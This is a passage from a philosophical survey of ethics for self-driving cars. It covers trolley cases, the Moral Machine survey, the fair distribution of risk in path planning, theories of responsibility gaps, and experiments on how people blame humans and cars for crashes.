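He has a similar answer to the objection about risk. If a planner multiplies the chance of each outcome by its badness, someone has to decide how bad each outcome is, and trolley cases can help with that. This is a good defence of using them to decide which factors should count, but they are less helpful for deciding how much each factor should count. An engineer who learns that killing is worse than letting die still doesn't know how much extra risk to accept to avoid killing.

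In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) criticises the reliance on trolley cases but uses a similar case himself. If a car that always minimised injury had to hit one of two motorcyclists, it would hit the one wearing a helmet, which many people would find unfair. In ordinary driving, the same rule could make cars pass closer to cyclists who wear helmets.

Keeling accepts that trolley cases make poor instructions for a car, partly because the car can rarely identify with certainty who is in front of it. He would instead use them to help designers work out what matters.

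### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, is the largest survey of trolley-style choices about cars. Volunteers on a website saw pictures of a car that could stay on course or swerve, and chose what it should do. Each volunteer judged 13 scenarios at a time. The researchers varied nine factors, including the number, age and sex of the victims and whether they were passengers or pedestrians, people or animals.

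*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) reports that the survey collected almost 40 million judgements from 233 countries, on nearly 26 million distinct scenarios. Worldwide, respondents strongly preferred sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries fell into a Western, an Eastern and a Southern cluster. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where the preference for people over animals was not very strong.

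The sample was huge but not representative, because anyone could take part as often as they liked. A more basic problem is that each scenario specified exactly who the possible victims were and what would happen to them, whereas a real car can only estimate the probabilities of both. Someone may choose to save a child instead of a pensioner when one of them is certain to die, but that choice doesn't settle how much extra danger the pensioner should face to make the child slightly safer.

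Krügel's own surveys included these probabilities. Participants cared about both the likelihood and the severity of a collision, so a car that avoided as many collisions as possible, regardless of severity, wouldn't match their preferences.

The Moral Machine's scenarios also ended at the moment of impact, so they left out what a car does after a collision. In 2023, Cruise lost its licence in San Francisco after one of its robotaxis ran over a pedestrian and dragged her several metres. Participants in another of Krügel's studies strongly preferred cars that could detect a collision and respond properly, and said they would pay for the technology.

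### Small risks on every pass

A human driver knows roughly what it means to slow down near a crossing, but software needs an exact speed. Himmelreich thinks ordinary driving matters ethically partly for this reason and partly because the whole fleet repeats whatever its makers decide. Training the software to copy human drivers doesn't solve the problem because, according to evidence Himmelreich cites, drivers' willingness to yield varies with a pedestrian's race and age.

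Suppose a car has to pass between a lorry and a cyclist. It can stay in the middle of its lane or move 20 centimetres away from the lorry, towards the cyclist. The figures below are invented, and they leave out the lorry driver, who is unlikely to be hurt.

| | Middle of the lane | 20 cm towards the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hitting the lorry on one pass | 4 in 10 million | 2 in 10 million |
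| Chance of hitting the cyclist on one pass | 1 in 10 million | 2 in 10 million |
| Collisions in 100 million passes | 50 | 40 |
| Serious injuries to passengers (30% of lorry collisions) | 12 | 6 |
| Serious injuries to cyclists (50% of cyclist collisions) | 5 | 10 |
| All serious injuries | 17 | 16 |

A fleet of Waymo's size provides 500,000 rides a week. If each ride included four of these passes, the fleet would make about 100 million a year. Moving over would prevent ten collisions and one serious injury a year, but twice as many cyclists would be badly hurt. Nobody watching a single pass would see anything wrong. After a crash with a cyclist, there would be about a 50% chance that the car would have hit that cyclist even if it had not moved over.

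Google has patented a similar idea. Goodall describes a car that is between a large truck and a small car and moves closer to the small car. He assumes this is meant to make everyone safer overall, and objects that it shifts risk to people in small cars without their consent. *All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025) cites the same patent as an example of a car reducing its own risk. Both interpretations are plausible because moving away from a truck also protects the car's passengers, so an observer can't tell from the car's position whether its maker was being impartial or selfish.

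Goodall would have cars use risk management, which compares manoeuvres by harm and probability, as the path-scoring formula does. In an example from another Google patent, a car stuck behind a truck at traffic lights could change lanes to get a better view. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, which multiply to a penalty of 1. Losing information from a camera has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%, which also gives 1. The numbers are only examples, but with this method a remote chance of killing someone can count the same as a likelier loss of camera information.

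This approach allows investigators to inspect the numbers after a crash and regulators to change them. Its main weakness, which Goodall acknowledges, is that it ignores who benefits from a risk. In the lane example, only the passenger benefits, by getting a ride, although the cyclist is also put at risk. Koopman and Widen, in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, similarly warn that a technology can reduce total risk while transferring some of it to other people.

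*Trolleys, Risk and Consequences*, an essay by a former member of Google's self-driving team, calls trolley dilemmas "ridiculously rare" and argues that the true moral issue in driving is deliberately exposing others to risk. The lane example supports this view, because whoever sets the 20 centimetres makes a life-and-death choice without ever knowing whose life it affected.

### A planner designed to distribute risk fairly

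Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to build fairness into the software that picks a car's path. For each possible path, their planner estimates the risk to every road user separately, rating the harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate is based on American crash records and depends on factors such as speed, mass, the angle of impact and whether the person is inside a vehicle. The researchers deliberately left out age and gender.

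The planner rules out any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no other path is available. It then scores the remaining paths for comfort, progress and risk. The risk part combines four more principles:

risk cost = a × (average risk − discount for responsibility) + b × inequality of risk + c × worst possible harm

The weights a, b and c determine how much each principle counts. The table applies the principles to the lane example, with risks in serious injuries per 100 million passes.

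| Principle | What the planner measures | Middle of the lane | Towards the cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise overall risk | Average of the two people's risks | 8.5 | 8 |
| Treat people equally | Difference between their risks | 7 | 4 |
| Give priority to the worst-off | Greatest possible harm, however unlikely | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Take account of responsibility | Discount for anyone who caused the danger | None | None |

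On these figures, two principles favour moving towards the cyclist and the other two are neutral. The planner would therefore move the car towards the cyclist if both paths were below the risk ceiling and equally quick and comfortable. None of the five principles addresses Goodall's complaint that the cyclist gets nothing in return for the risk.

The responsibility principle is also debatable. It gives less weight to the risk to people who break traffic rules, partly to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars that they know will stop. The planner always gives some weight to everyone, but the reduction could apply to a child who runs out from behind a van, and a planner that ignores age could not exempt her for being a child.

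Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios and released its code. They found that a planner that puts its own passengers' safety first can increase the risk to more vulnerable road users.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner estimates risk only from the car's perspective. A driver who has the car in her blind spot can't predict its movements as well as it can predict hers, so the risk may be greater from her perspective. Their own planner also estimates risk from other road users' perspectives. They ran it in 683 simulated scenarios, mostly at T-junctions, and compared a version that minimised the car's own risk with one that balanced everyone's. The balanced version increased the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% but reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to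 22.3%. A purely altruistic version performed worst overall, because it put the car in so much danger.

The results are encouraging for a carmaker that wants to protect people outside the car without making its passengers much less safe. But the other road users in these simulations never reacted to the car, and the researchers had to set by hand how well those road users could predict what the car would do.

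### Programming in advance and acting on the spot

Nyholm and Smids argue that people make the most morally important decision when they plan how cars will respond, and that the cars' own "decisions" only carry it out. The timing of a decision may also affect what is permissible. *Getting machines to do your dirty work* (Francis and Karhu, 2023) argues that it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do something that would be wrong for a person to do on the spot.

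One reason is that other people can foresee what the machine will do. Francis and Karhu imagine police robots that respond to every kidnapping with lethal force and kill the hostages as well as the kidnappers. If everyone knew this, there might be no more kidnappings. Programming the robots this way could then be permissible, although it would be wrong to order such an attack during a real kidnapping. Giving less weight to the safety of pedestrians who break the rules could work in a similar way if it persuaded people not to step in front of cars. But it can't deter a small child who has never heard of it, so it would only make her less safe.

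The other reason is that the programmers don't yet know who the victims will be. In another of the paper's examples, a disease will take one of three equally likely forms, each harmless to one of three patients and fatal to the other two. A drug would save those two but kill the third. Once doctors know which form the disease has taken, giving the drug means knowingly killing a patient who would otherwise live, and most people would object. Programming a robot beforehand to give the drug, whichever form the disease takes, cuts each patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, so all three have reason to want it.

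Gogoll and Müller rely on the same reasoning in their case for a mandatory rule, since they assume that everyone is equally likely to be in the larger group. But in the lane example, someone who cycles to work every day and never takes a robotaxi already knows, when the engineers choose the lane position, that moving over will make her less safe. The engineers can't justify that choice to her by pointing out that they don't know who she is.

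A maker cannot excuse a bad rule by saying that any one car will hardly ever use it. If each car has a 0.01% chance of meeting a certain kind of emergency, the chance that at least one of 100,000 cars will meet it is about 99.995%.

The philosopher Johann Frick rejects this kind of argument from advance planning. He thinks each stage of a procedure must be justifiable to everyone at the time it happens, even if a machine carries it out. Francis and Karhu reply that machines aren't moral agents, so once people have justified programming and deploying one, its actions need no further justification. They accept that a plan makes sense only if nobody will be able to stop the machine later, but a swerve is too quick for anyone to stop.

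Their reply therefore depends on the car not being an agent. If Floridi and Sanders are right that a car's act can be wrong even when nobody is to blame, the swerve might be wrong even if the programming is permissible.

### Choices that nobody considered

The car chooses in the sense that it selects a path using facts that nobody knew when they wrote the software, such as how far away a cyclist is. But when engineers have set by hand the weights it uses to compare paths, the car resembles a thermostat, which determines when the heating comes on but not how warm the house should be.

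Himmelreich points out that trolley cases suit software that follows explicit principles. The makers of a learned planner, by contrast, may never have set a weight for a cyclist, let alone considered an empty car with a cyclist on one side and a wall on the other. If so, they made no decision about this situation for the car to carry out.

But this difference is easy to exaggerate, since engineers who write weights by hand don't foresee every traffic situation either. And if no human decided that the car should hit the cyclist, it doesn't follow that the car did. Perhaps nobody decided, just as nobody decides which houses a storm will damage.

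The comparison with a storm is too generous to the makers, though, because they can test how the planner behaves. Suppose they simulate 10,000 versions of the narrow street, and in 3,000 of them the car hits the cyclist when it could have hit the wall. If they release the software anyway, they have accepted that behaviour, even though nobody explicitly programmed it. Releasing it without running the test also means accepting the risk of behaviour they don't know about.

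Francis and Karhu describe programming as giving a machine a disposition to act in certain ways, and that description fits training at least as well. So a learned planner weakens the claim that the car carries out someone's decision about a particular crash, but people still choose to put a car with those dispositions on the road. The car becomes less like a standing order and more like an employee hired after a short interview, whose manager is responsible for hiring him but may be surprised by what he does. Unlike the employee, the car doesn't consider whether what it has learned is right.

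### What the industry's experts would choose

If the important decisions come before the drive, the views of the people who make them matter. Milford and colleagues interviewed 46 experts, 33 of whom had worked directly on developing self-driving cars. Three others worked for regulators, and most of the rest had experience in artificial intelligence or traffic control.

The experts considered two cases. In one, a car comes round a blind bend and cannot avoid hitting one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car. If the car stays on course, the crash will kill its occupant, and if it swerves onto the pavement, a pedestrian will die instead. The interviewers then varied the details, for example by adding people or putting a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road, to see whether the experts changed their minds.

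| Response to the changes | Experts |
|---|---|
| Changed their opinion in both cases | 8 |
| Changed it only in the pedestrian case | 6 |
| Changed it only in the boulder case | 2 |
| Kept their opinion in both cases | 13 |
| Wavered without committing to a new opinion | 11 |
| Avoided the question | 6 |

Seventeen experts cited the number of lives at stake, although some did so for practical reasons. One argued that a car should steer towards a single person because it is harder to predict how a group will move. Ten thought it very important to follow the rules of the road, and ten cited responsibility or risk. In the boulder case, eight refused to put the pedestrian in danger whatever the details, because the occupant, unlike the pedestrian, had accepted the risk of travelling. Five would consider whether the possible victims were good people or valuable to society, which a car has no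 way of determining. Three insisted on protecting the occupant.

The interviews can't show how common these views are in the industry, because nearly all the experts worked in Western countries and the interviewers varied the details from person to person. But the interviews suggest that experts have no shared answer for cars to implement, and that many have no settled answer of their own.

Some experts who avoided the question may have had good reasons. One objected that a real car has more than two options and should distribute risk according to several principles, which is close to what Geisslinger and colleagues built. Another said that saving a school bus full of children instead of one person sounded better for the company's public relations, then added that killing one person didn't sound good either.

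## Who is responsible for a death if the car cannot be

If people make the important decisions before a car sets off, they seem responsible when it kills someone, though they may have decided carefully and still not have foreseen the death. Suppose a removal worker carries a large mirror across a road at dusk. The sensors on an approaching robotaxi pick up a reflection of empty road, and the driving system detects him a second too late to avoid killing him. The maker had tested the system thoroughly, including beside shop windows, and this mistake had not occurred in any test or earlier trip. The operator had maintained the car, the regulator had approved it, and the passenger was reading in the back.

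When a self-driving car kills a person, there is a responsibility gap if someone ought to be responsible for the death but nobody fittingly is. When lightning kills a walker, there is no gap, because nobody ought to be responsible. Anyone arguing for a gap therefore has to show both that no one meets the conditions for responsibility and that someone ought to be responsible.

### Makers who can't predict and users who can't control

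Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, began with how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. The user is responsible for what a machine does when it works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible when it doesn't. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. This seems fair because responsibility goes to whoever had control.

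Machines that learn don't fit this division. Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day makes an executive wait half an hour and miss an important meeting. The lift isn't faulty, because it learns by trial and error and some errors are unavoidable. Its maker couldn't have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings after installation. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for what they do. He also thinks that society can't realistically give them up.

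Matthias describes programmers as gradually losing control. A programmer who writes every instruction can find and correct an error, but one who trains a neural network can't read what it has learned and can only test how it behaves. If the network keeps learning in use, the test results go out of date. When driving software stays fixed between updates, the maker can test the exact version it is about to release, so a responsibility gap is less likely for today's cars than for Matthias's lift. His argument still applies to the mirror, which nobody thought to test.

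A maker's responsibility also depends on what it has to be able to predict. Matthias dismisses statistics because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best is no guarantee against a particular error. Suppose, with invented figures, that a maker expects its cars to kill 0.5 people per 100 million miles, and that its fleet drives 400 million miles a year. It should expect two deaths a year, and the chance of at least one is about 86%. The maker can therefore foresee that a death is likely, though not who will die or how. Not knowing about mirrors may excuse it for this particular mistake, but it must still justify putting the fleet on the road. Saving more lives than the cars take would be a good justification.

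### Sparrow's argument from punishment

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft does this for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because it has malfunctioned or misunderstood its orders.

The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. More importantly, a machine that learns can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they would if an artillery shell landed off target. Sparrow accepts this for a weapon that is merely unreliable, but if the weapon really chooses its own targets,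 the officer would be held responsible for choices he didn't control.

The remaining candidate is the machine. Sparrow argues that anything that can be blamed must also be punishable, and that punishment requires suffering. People could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but they wouldn't be punishing it unless it suffered in a way that could move them to sympathy or remorse. If it did suffer that way and turned out to be innocent, they would have seriously wronged it. On this view, only a moral patient could be responsible for a death, and scrapping the robotaxi that hit the removal worker wouldn't punish anything.

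Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't fully control them, but who don't understand enough to be responsible for what they do. He thinks a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death, partly out of respect for the dead and their relatives, so it would be wrong to use weapons that cause deaths no one can be responsible for.

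Sparrow's argument is harder to apply to current cars. It concerns machines with something like beliefs and values that they can revise for themselves, and he accepts that existing weapons are more like artillery. A robotaxi whose makers set its objectives is probably closer to artillery, so the operator that sent it out would be responsible for the death. Sparrow also assumes that nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does autonomously. That seems wrong, because someone who hires a killer is responsible for the murder even though the killer freely chose to kill.

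The rules of war don't apply to traffic either. People tolerate roads even though some deaths on them, such as those caused by unexpected black ice, are nobody's fault. Sparrow's point about relatives applies more easily to traffic, since the removal worker's family can reasonably expect someone to explain why he died.

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), Michael Robillard contends that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent presupposition and that autonomous weapons aren't morally problematic in principle. The presupposition may be incoherent because a machine that truly made its own decisions would seem to be a candidate for responsibility itself, while any other machine's decisions would really be those of the people behind it. The best reply is Sparrow's example of child soldiers, who do seem to make decisions for which they aren't fully responsible.

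### The wish to punish someone

Danaher describes a different gap, which he calls a retribution gap, between people's wish to punish someone and the lack of anyone who deserves it. According to *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (de Jong, 2019), Danaher thinks it is easier to settle who should pay for a robot's wrongdoing than who deserves blame for it. The law can make a company compensate the victim's family without finding anyone at fault, but it may still seem wrong to blame a programmer who couldn't reasonably have foreseen the crash.

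One remedy would be to apply the military idea of command responsibility and decide in advance to hold, for example, a carmaker's senior managers responsible for whatever its cars do. Danaher objects that the managers might get far more blame than they deserve, that the threat of blame might discourage companies from developing useful machines, and that the rule would be hard to apply when many loosely connected organisations built the machine. If courts relaxed the rule to match what each manager deserved, the blame might no longer seem proportionate to the harm.

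A retribution gap is a social problem because a family that wants someone punished may press for a scapegoat, but it isn't evidence that anyone has escaped deserved blame. De Jong distinguishes recognising that people want retribution from saying they are right to want it. If nobody deserves punishment for the removal worker's death, the wish to punish someone is a reason to explain the death more clearly and perhaps to compensate his family more generously.

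Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone could agree in advance to take the blame in exchange for the social prestige of holding a particular office. De Jong notes that Volvo, Google and Mercedes had made similar promises to accept full responsibility if one of their autonomous cars caused a collision. Such promises are useful because they let victims know whom to turn to and can create a duty to pay. But they can't make anyone guilty, just as a mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence doesn't become guilty of his crime.

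Danaher has since argued that some gaps could be welcome, because machines could spare people from making tragic choices and living with the guilt. This is appealing for the last second before a crash, when a human driver might have to choose whom to hit, but less so for the decision to release the software. The people who make that decision have time to think and probably should feel responsible for it.

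### Nyholm's grades of agency

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, thinks that arguments for a responsibility gap treat machines as more independent than they are. Unpredictability alone doesn't create a gap, because someone who knowingly uses a dangerous machine that behaves at random can be held responsible for the harm it does. A gap would require a machine that acted on its own, outside human control. He distinguishes several grades of agency, each within a limited area of activity such as traffic, to find out whether a car is such a machine.

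| Grade of agency | What the agent does | Car | Small child | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Pursues goals in response to its surroundings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principled | Also follows rules while pursuing them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised and deferential | Does so under an authority that can stop it or take over | Yes | Yes | Yes, but can also act unsupervised |
| Responsible | Understands criticism, and can defend its actions or change them in response | No | No | Yes |

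A child and a car are the same in this table, but Nyholm thinks only the child can act on her own initiative. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. If her parents tell her to rake the leaves and supervise her, she is acting together with them, even if she does most of the raking. A car is always in the position of the child raking leaves. Its passenger decides where to go, and designers and lawmakers decide how safely it should drive and which rules it must follow. Nyholm concludes that the car is collaborating with these people, who are in charge.

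He uses a bank robbery to show who is responsible in such a collaboration. An adult and a child rob a bank together. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. The adult is responsible because he started the robbery, manages it and, unlike the child, is a fully responsible agent.

Nyholm applies this to two crashes in 2016. In February, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California. Nobody was hurt, and Google accepted some responsibility. In May, a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man in the Tesla died. Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised improvements.

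Nyholm bases a simplified case on each crash. If a person in the car is supervising and would take over when necessary, he thinks it makes sense to hold that person responsible, as Tesla did. If the makers monitor how the car performs and update it as they see fit, they are mainly responsible. But a single car can fit both descriptions, since Tesla expected its customer to supervise and also controlled the updates.

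To find the right people in a particular case, Nyholm suggests asking:

- Who is supervising and controlling the car?
- Who can start it, take over or stop it?
- Whose preferences determine how it drives?
- Who is best placed to observe how it behaves on the road?
- Who understands, at least in outline, how it works?

He adds that ownership and people's roles matter too. For the robotaxi that hit the removal worker, nearly all of these factors point to the company that runs and updates it. The passenger chose the destination and might have had a way to stop the car, but she had little to do with how it drove.

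De Jong replies that the answers can be different people. One person may be able to stop a car while a second updates its software and a third is best placed to monitor it. When an owner sends her car to the grocery shop, she and the company that programmed its navigation have separate aims and aren't working as a team. Several other groups may have written parts of the software. De Jong argues that identifying all these people still doesn't show how to divide responsibility among them, so worries about gaps remain justified.

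This is a serious practical problem, but not always a responsibility gap. If two companies were both careless and nobody can say which was worse, both still deserve blame. A gap is more likely if several firms each made a small, reasonable choice and the combination killed someone. For example, a camera supplier might have reduced glare in a way that made reflections look more realistic, while another firm trained the network on older, harsher images. It would be hard to blame either firm, though arguably someone should have been responsible for checking how the parts worked together.

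### Working with a car or using one

The philosopher Sebastian Köhler agrees with Nyholm that cars have supervised agency and that the adult is responsible for the bank robbery, but he denies that a person and a car act together. Two people who go for a walk together differ from two strangers who happen to walk side by side. On Michael Bratman's account of the difference, which Köhler thinks suits Nyholm best, people act together only if each intends that they do so, their plans fit together, and both know all this. A robotaxi needs no such intention because it only has to aim for the address, and its passenger only has to intend to use it to get there.

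Other accounts of joint action are even less favourable to Nyholm. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who act together take on obligations to one another, and a car can't take on obligations if it lacks the abilities of a moral agent.

Köhler thinks a car is an instrument, even if it is also a simple kind of agent. People already use animals as instruments. Whoever trains and sells a police dog must train it well, make sure its handler can control it, and explain the risks. The handler must not let it attack bystanders. If the dog injures someone, a trainer or handler who fell short of these standards is responsible. According to Köhler, if a bystander has a 5% chance of injury, everyone's responsibility is the same whether the risk comes from a dog or from a machine that behaves unpredictably.

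If everyone took proper care and the risk was low enough, he regards the harm as an accident for which nobody needs to be responsible. On this view, the removal worker's death might not leave a responsibility gap.

This explanation is simpler than Nyholm's, and it also fits the bank robbery, since the adult is using the child. It doesn't settle how much care is enough, which is the hardest question. Since a whole fleet can repeat one mistake, a robotaxi company should probably have to meet a much higher standard than a dog handler, including looking for unusual objects that confuse its cars.

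### What it is like to be driven

The user of an instrument can usually control it, but the person inside a self-driving car may not be able to. Coeckelbergh approaches this problem through the experience of travelling in one. He argues that a responsible person must meet the usual conditions of control and knowledge, and must also experience the people around her as people to whom she owes something. This is already difficult in an ordinary car, because a driver often sees other cars rather than the people inside them.

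In a self-driving car, the driver becomes a passenger. She no longer controls the car, doesn't have to pay attention to the road, and gradually loses her driving skills. Coeckelbergh concludes that if the car does all the driving, she can't exercise responsibility for the driving and other people can't ascribe that responsibility to her. A partly automated car may not solve the problem, since she may be out of practice and paying little attention when she has to take over.

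This weakens the case for blaming people like the customer in Nyholm's Tesla example but doesn't remove it. A lifeguard who finds the job boring still has a duty to watch the pool. But if a company gives people a supervising task that it knows most of them will do badly, it shares the blame when they fail.

### Sharing the cost of bad luck

Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin also doubt that users of self-driving cars have a duty to keep watch. According to Nyholm's summary, they think crashes will be so rare that it would be unfair to expect users to pay enough attention to prevent them. They don't want to hold manufacturers responsible either, because this might discourage companies from developing cars that could do a lot of good.

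They then ask whether users are responsible simply because they expose other people to risk:

1. Everyone who uses a self-driving car imposes a similar risk on others.
2. Whether one particular user's car harms anyone is a matter of luck.
3. Luck alone shouldn't determine who is responsible.
4. Therefore all users should bear the responsibility together, through compulsory insurance or a tax.

This argument is persuasive for private owners. At the invented rate of 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, an owner whose car travels 10,000 miles a year has a 1 in 20,000 chance that it will kill someone that year. If it does, it would be harsh to treat her very differently from 19,999 others who did the same thing. The argument does much less to excuse a company whose fleet covers 400 million miles a year. Which of its cars kills someone is a matter of luck, but the company can expect about two deaths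 a year.

For robotaxis, passengers could pay the tax through their fares. A fleet that provides 500,000 rides a week provides 26 million a year. If a court set the compensation for the removal worker's death at $10 million, covering it over a year would add about 38 cents to each fare. This would be a sensible way to support his family. But users would share only liability for his death, not moral responsibility, since it would be odd to tell a woman who took one robotaxi to the airport that she was partly to blame.

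Matthias similarly mentions taxes and insurance as ways to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Nyholm doubts they would satisfy people who want to see someone punished. The proposal also shouldn't protect a manufacturer that has done something wrong. A company that hid a known fault would deserve blame even if blaming it discouraged other companies from building cars.

### Tracing a death back to people

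Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, accepts that sometimes nobody controls or foresees what a machine does when it harms someone. She denies that this leaves a gap in responsibility, because people can be responsible for harm that results from their earlier decisions. A drunk driver may have little control when he hits a child, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and then drive.

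She argues that delegating a task to a machine creates a similar connection. The machine is a proxy, and its principals are as answerable for the results as if they had acted personally, because they set the task in motion, authorise the machine to do it, and let it take the place of a person. Setting something in motion isn't enough alone, since someone who organises a cricket match isn't responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder.

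In her main example, Jacinta is travelling to the supermarket in a self-driving car she has named Myrtle. Trees cast striped shadows across the road, and the car is slow to detect a small child who runs out. It asks Jacinta to take over, but she doesn't have enough time, and it hits and injures the child.

Porter identifies principals at three levels. Jacinta handed over the driving, the regulators approved the car, and the engineers set its operating limits. All of them must be ready to justify their part in the decision, even if they couldn't have foreseen the injury. Whether they are also to blame depends on their answers. They are to blame if they were negligent, if their purpose didn't justify the risk, or if they ignored moral questions about the risk, such as whether the people exposed to it also benefit.

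So Jacinta may be to blame if she only wanted to enjoy a new toy, but perhaps not if she chose the car to improve safety or reduce pollution. Regulators would be to blame if they approved self-driving cars mainly to show off British technology. Engineers would also be to blame if their priority was to help the manufacturer sell as many cheap cars as possible.

The best part of Porter's account is that it separates the duty to answer from blame. The removal worker's family can therefore demand an explanation from the company and the regulator without first proving that someone did wrong. But her standard for blame seems too strict. Suppose Jacinta's car is half as likely to hit a child as she is when she drives herself. If she takes a pointless trip in it, she endangers children less than she would by driving the same route, yet she may be to blame under Porter's standard for delegating the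 driving.

Porter defends her strictness by saying that machines impose an especially serious kind of risk, because they can behave in surprising ways that nobody directly controls. Their unpredictability is a good reason to test them carefully, but it hardly justifies blaming someone for choosing the safer way to travel.

Porter's description of someone who delegates driving fits a robotaxi company much better than it fits the passenger, because the company chose to replace its drivers with software.

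### Who answers for the removal worker's death

The table applies each account to the robotaxi and the mirror, assuming that everyone involved took reasonable care. It leaves out Danaher's retribution gap because that concerns the wish to punish someone, not who ought to answer for what happened.

| Account | Who answers for the death | Whether it needs a passenger who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
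| Matthias | Nobody, because nobody could predict or control the mistake | No |
| Sparrow | The operator, if the car is like artillery; nobody, if it truly makes its own choices | No |
| Nyholm | The company that monitors and updates the car | Only to hold the passenger responsible as a supervisor |
| Köhler | Nobody, because it was an accident | Only to hold the passenger responsible for failing to step in |
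| Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin | All users together, through insurance or a tax | No |
| Porter | The company's engineers, the regulators and whoever handed over the driving, though they may not be to blame | No |

Tesla said in 2016 that the customer was responsible, but that answer requires someone who can intervene. The robotaxi's passenger had no steering wheel, and with only a second to react, a stop button would have been little use. A driver supervising the same software might have noticed the man's shoes under the mirror. Investigators would then have to ask whether she was watching the road and had enough time to brake.

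The answers would also change if there were a second death. After investigating the first, the company would know that mirrors can fool its cars. Suppose that six months later another of its cars kills someone carrying a mirror, and the company has neither corrected the software nor restricted where the cars can go. It could have foreseen this death and acted to prevent it, so it would meet even Matthias's conditions for responsibility.

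## How people assign blame for crashes in experiments

Philosophers disagree about who should answer for a death like the removal worker's. Psychologists have studied whom people actually blame, usually by giving them a short story about a crash and asking them to rate each party's blame from 0 to 100. These ratings can help predict whether the public will feel a retribution gap or accept a rule for cars, but they can't show that a car deserves blame. They also suggest whether people see the car as a proxy, an agent or a patient.

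### When the owner decided what the car would do

*Autonomous Vehicles and the Attribution of Moral Responsibility* (2019), by the psychologists Ryan McManus and Abraham Rutchick, is the closest test of the view that a car is its owner's proxy. Participants read about a crash that killed either a car's owner or two construction workers. In some versions the owner was driving an ordinary car. In others the car drove itself, and either the maker or the owner had programmed it.

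Participants blamed the owner less when the car was driving, unless he had programmed it himself. They seem to have treated the car as his proxy only when he, rather than the maker, had decided how it would act. Lin predicted something like this when he warned that ethics settings would move responsibility to customers.

McManus and Rutchick also described cars with an override. If the owner could have taken over but didn't, participants blamed him about as much as someone driving an ordinary car, even though he may have had only a second to react. They blamed him more if he did take over.

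A later study by McManus, Rutchick and a colleague, *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024), found that drivers and soldiers got more blame than people who left the same work to a machine. Blame also shifted to other parties when the user was less involved in the harm or didn't know about the programming that led to it. So a Tesla owner who picks the Mad Max profile without knowing its crash rate might get less blame than one who knows it, which fits Millar's demand that makers explain the options.

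People may also be inclined to blame owners in general. In three experiments from *The Double Standard of Ownership*, participants never blamed property that can act for itself more than they blamed its owner. They always considered the two together, though, and might have blamed the property more if they had considered it alone.

### When a person and a car both make a mistake

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and their colleagues (2020) studied cars that a person and a machine control together. One drives and the other monitors, ready to step in. The car kills a pedestrian in every story. In one kind, the driver is on a safe course and the monitor wrongly swerves. In another, the driver is heading for the pedestrian and the monitor does nothing, so both make a mistake.

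When only the person or only the machine made a mistake, participants mostly blamed the one that made it. In the first study, for example, a machine that wrongly took over from a person received a blame score of 84, and the person received 19.

The results were different when both erred. The table gives the average ratings from the second study, as reported in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an early version of the work. It covers only stories in which nobody swerved to save the pedestrian.

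| Who was in control | Rating of the person | Rating of the car or its company |
|---|---|---|
| Person drives alone | 76 | 36 |
| Person drives, car monitors | 73 | 49 |
| Car drives, person monitors | 70 | 60 |
| Car drives alone | 33 | 76 |

A car that drove alone got as much blame as a person who drove alone, with both rated 76. When a person was monitoring and also failed to act, the car's blame rating fell to 60, although it had made the same mistake. When a person shared control with a car, the person's rating fell much less, to no lower than 70.

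Awad and Levine worry that juries will therefore be too lenient with carmakers. However, the difference varied greatly between their five studies:

| Study | People in the comparison | What they read | Extra blame for the person, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 online workers | Short story | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 online workers | Short story | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 online workers | Short story in which the car could hit one pedestrian or five | 3.6 |
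| 4 | 375 online workers | Mock news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 people representative of the US population | Mock news article | 2.6 |

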